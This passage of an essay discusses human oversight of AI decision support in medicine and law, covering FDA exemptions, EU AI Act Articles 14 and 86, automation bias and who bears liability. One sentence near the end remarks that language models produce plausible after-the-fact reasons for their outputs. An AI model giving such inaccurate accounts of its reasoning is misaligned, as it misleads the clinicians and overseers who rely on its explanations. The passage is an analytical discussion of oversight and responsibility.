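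Much of this is evidence about the software in general. A doctor who reads that the software was tested mostly on older patients can be more careful when using it for a child. This partly answers those who would rather rely on tested accuracy than on explanations. For the doctor to judge the advice about a particular patient, the FDA relies on the patient-specific information and on the doctor's ability to see how the software's logic applies to it.

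The FDA does not consider software for urgent, critical decisions to meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasons properly. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may therefore be exempt from device regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours is not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth but did not explain when a decision counts as time-critical.

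Ordinary practice may not allow enough time either. In the Kenyan trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes, which covered everything the clinician had to do for the patient. The AI-trained doctors who received ChatGPT advice with planted errors had an average of 12.5 minutes for each written case, and the errors still lowered their scores.

The third condition reflects another assumption, that a list of options leaves more room for judgement than a single answer. The FDA normally expects software to offer such a list, which may be in order of priority. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the agency does not intend to enforce the rules against software that recommends a single option when only that option is clinically appropriate. But somebody has to decide that the alternatives are inappropriate, and if the developer does so in advance, the doctor may never see them.

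A list does not always protect the user's judgement. The radiologists who worked with GPT-4 followed its wrong diagnoses far more often when these appeared at the top of a ranked list than when they appeared alone. Other differences between the lists and the single answers may have contributed to this result. The software also would not have qualified for the exemption, because the cases included scans. Even so, the result gives regulators a reason to test the assumption that a list protects judgement.

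The exemption also covers only software for professionals. Software that advises patients or their carers is still regulated, presumably because they are less able to evaluate the advice. The distinction is reasonable on average, but a licensed professional may not know the disease in question. The primary care physicians in the dermatology experiment, for example, usually failed to recognise the skin diseases without AI.

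### Oversight and explanation in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

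Article 14 is more realistic than a rule that only tells users to be careful, because it puts duties on the developer. But it relies on a suitable person with suitable tools being able to recognise a wrong output. It also implies that awareness of automation bias will help people resist it, yet the doctors in the ChatGPT trial were misled even though they had trained in evaluating such output.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that successful error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether there is an effective way to intervene. A radiologist may be well trained and free to overrule the software, yet have no way of knowing that it reacted to something irrelevant in the image, a problem that better training would not solve.

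Article 86 applies when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly harms someone's interests. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act lists these systems, which include tools for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness. The right does not generally cover diagnostic software that is high-risk because it is a medical device, so the patient with the harmless mole could probably not rely on it.

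This article assumes that people can use an explanation to tell whether they have grounds to object, and sometimes they can. When GPT-3.5 understated one loan applicant's debt, she could have corrected it from her own bank statement. Her rival could not have, since he would not normally see her finances. Neither could have discovered a bias that shows up only across many decisions.

*Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026) gives the Act's original timetable, under which the main duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 August 2026, or later for some AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone these duties, including Article 14, to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Anyone relying on Article 14 therefore has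 to check the timetable as amended. The Commission did not propose to postpone Article 86, but that article depends on the same classification of high-risk systems.

| Rule | Who has to judge | What the rule assumes they can do |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | A health professional | Reach an independent judgement, given the basis for the advice and enough time |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | Interpret its output, recognise failures and resist automation bias |
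| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Use an explanation to understand a decision and see grounds for objecting |
| US rules on court filings | The lawyer who signs | Make a reasonable check of the law they cite |

The assumption about lawyers is the safest, at least for invented cases, because nearly any lawyer can check whether a case exists. The other three assumptions depend much more on the kind of error and on what the person already knows.

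### Why keep the user responsible?

Even a fallible reviewer stops some errors. In the 2024 records from Penda, clinicians did not act on 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations. In one case, a clinician overrode unsafe advice, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient. If the software had carried out its own recommendations, patients would not have had this protection. A fair assessment compares the imperfect human check with whatever would replace it, which might be no check at all.

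Responsibility also gives people a reason to check. Schwartz and LoDuca could have avoided their mistake with a few minutes' work, and a court that excused them would have encouraged others to skip that work. Castel accepted that lawyers may use AI tools but held that they remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. This rule does not require them to understand how ChatGPT works.

A rule that requires reasons can be valuable even if the first reader misses an error in them. Written reasons give a patient, a colleague or a court something specific to dispute later, often with more time and expert help. Avianca's lawyers could name the cases they had been unable to find, instead of arguing in general terms that ChatGPT was unreliable. A recommendation without reasons would have given them much less to dispute.

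Finally, patients can question a doctor about a decision, and a professional body can discipline the doctor. If a hospital could respond to every complaint by blaming a program, and the developer could say the program only offered suggestions, injured patients might have nobody to hold accountable.

### When the user could not have known

The argument against these rules is that they can leave people taking the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of catching. Madeira and colleagues describe psychiatrists who remain formally responsible but in practice defer to the software. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs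 a crash.

A psychiatrist whose software rates a patient's risk of suicide as low may be blamed for trusting a machine if they accept the rating, or for ignoring a validated tool if they override it. Madeira and colleagues cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively under legal pressure. The survey was not about AI, but it suggests that fear of blame can change decisions well before a case reaches court. Some doctors might follow the software mainly because agreement is easier to defend.

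Employers can add to this pressure. Penda ranked its clinicians by how many red alerts they left unresolved, which was reasonable because most of the alerts were good. But if a clinician in such a system follows a wrong alert, it would be unfair to put all the blame on them.

One answer is to divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the error. Madeira and colleagues propose that clinicians should answer for judgements about the individual patient, developers for design and testing, and hospitals for choosing the software, training staff and checking that it works locally. On this view, a lawyer who cites an invented case is responsible for failing to look it up. If skin software reacts to rulers in photographs, the developer is much better placed than the doctor to find out. If a hospital knows that its software misses many elbow fractures, it should warn the doctors who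 use it.

European law supports this division only in part. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and can make it easier for injured people to prove a product was defective. But a hospital can misuse a product that has no defect, for example by introducing it without training. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to help people bring claims based on fault, but listed it for withdrawal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such claims still depend on national law.

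Madeira and colleagues also want institutions to require clinicians to record their reasons for following or overriding important AI advice. These records could help a court distinguish careful judgement from blind acceptance. But writing them would take time from short consultations, and clinicians could decide on other grounds and then write a plausible reason, as language models do. They might also ask a language model to write the reason for them.

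Tests with planted errors could provide better evidence of what to expect from users. In the experiment with teaching videos, experts objected to fewer than half of the planted scores, even though they could have checked them. If most competent professionals miss an error under normal working conditions, it is hard to call one of them careless for missing it, and the developer or hospital should not count on their review as a safeguard. But common failure is not always an excuse. Hundreds of people have filed invented citations, yet courts can still reasonably expect lawyers to look up their cases because the check is quick and reliable.
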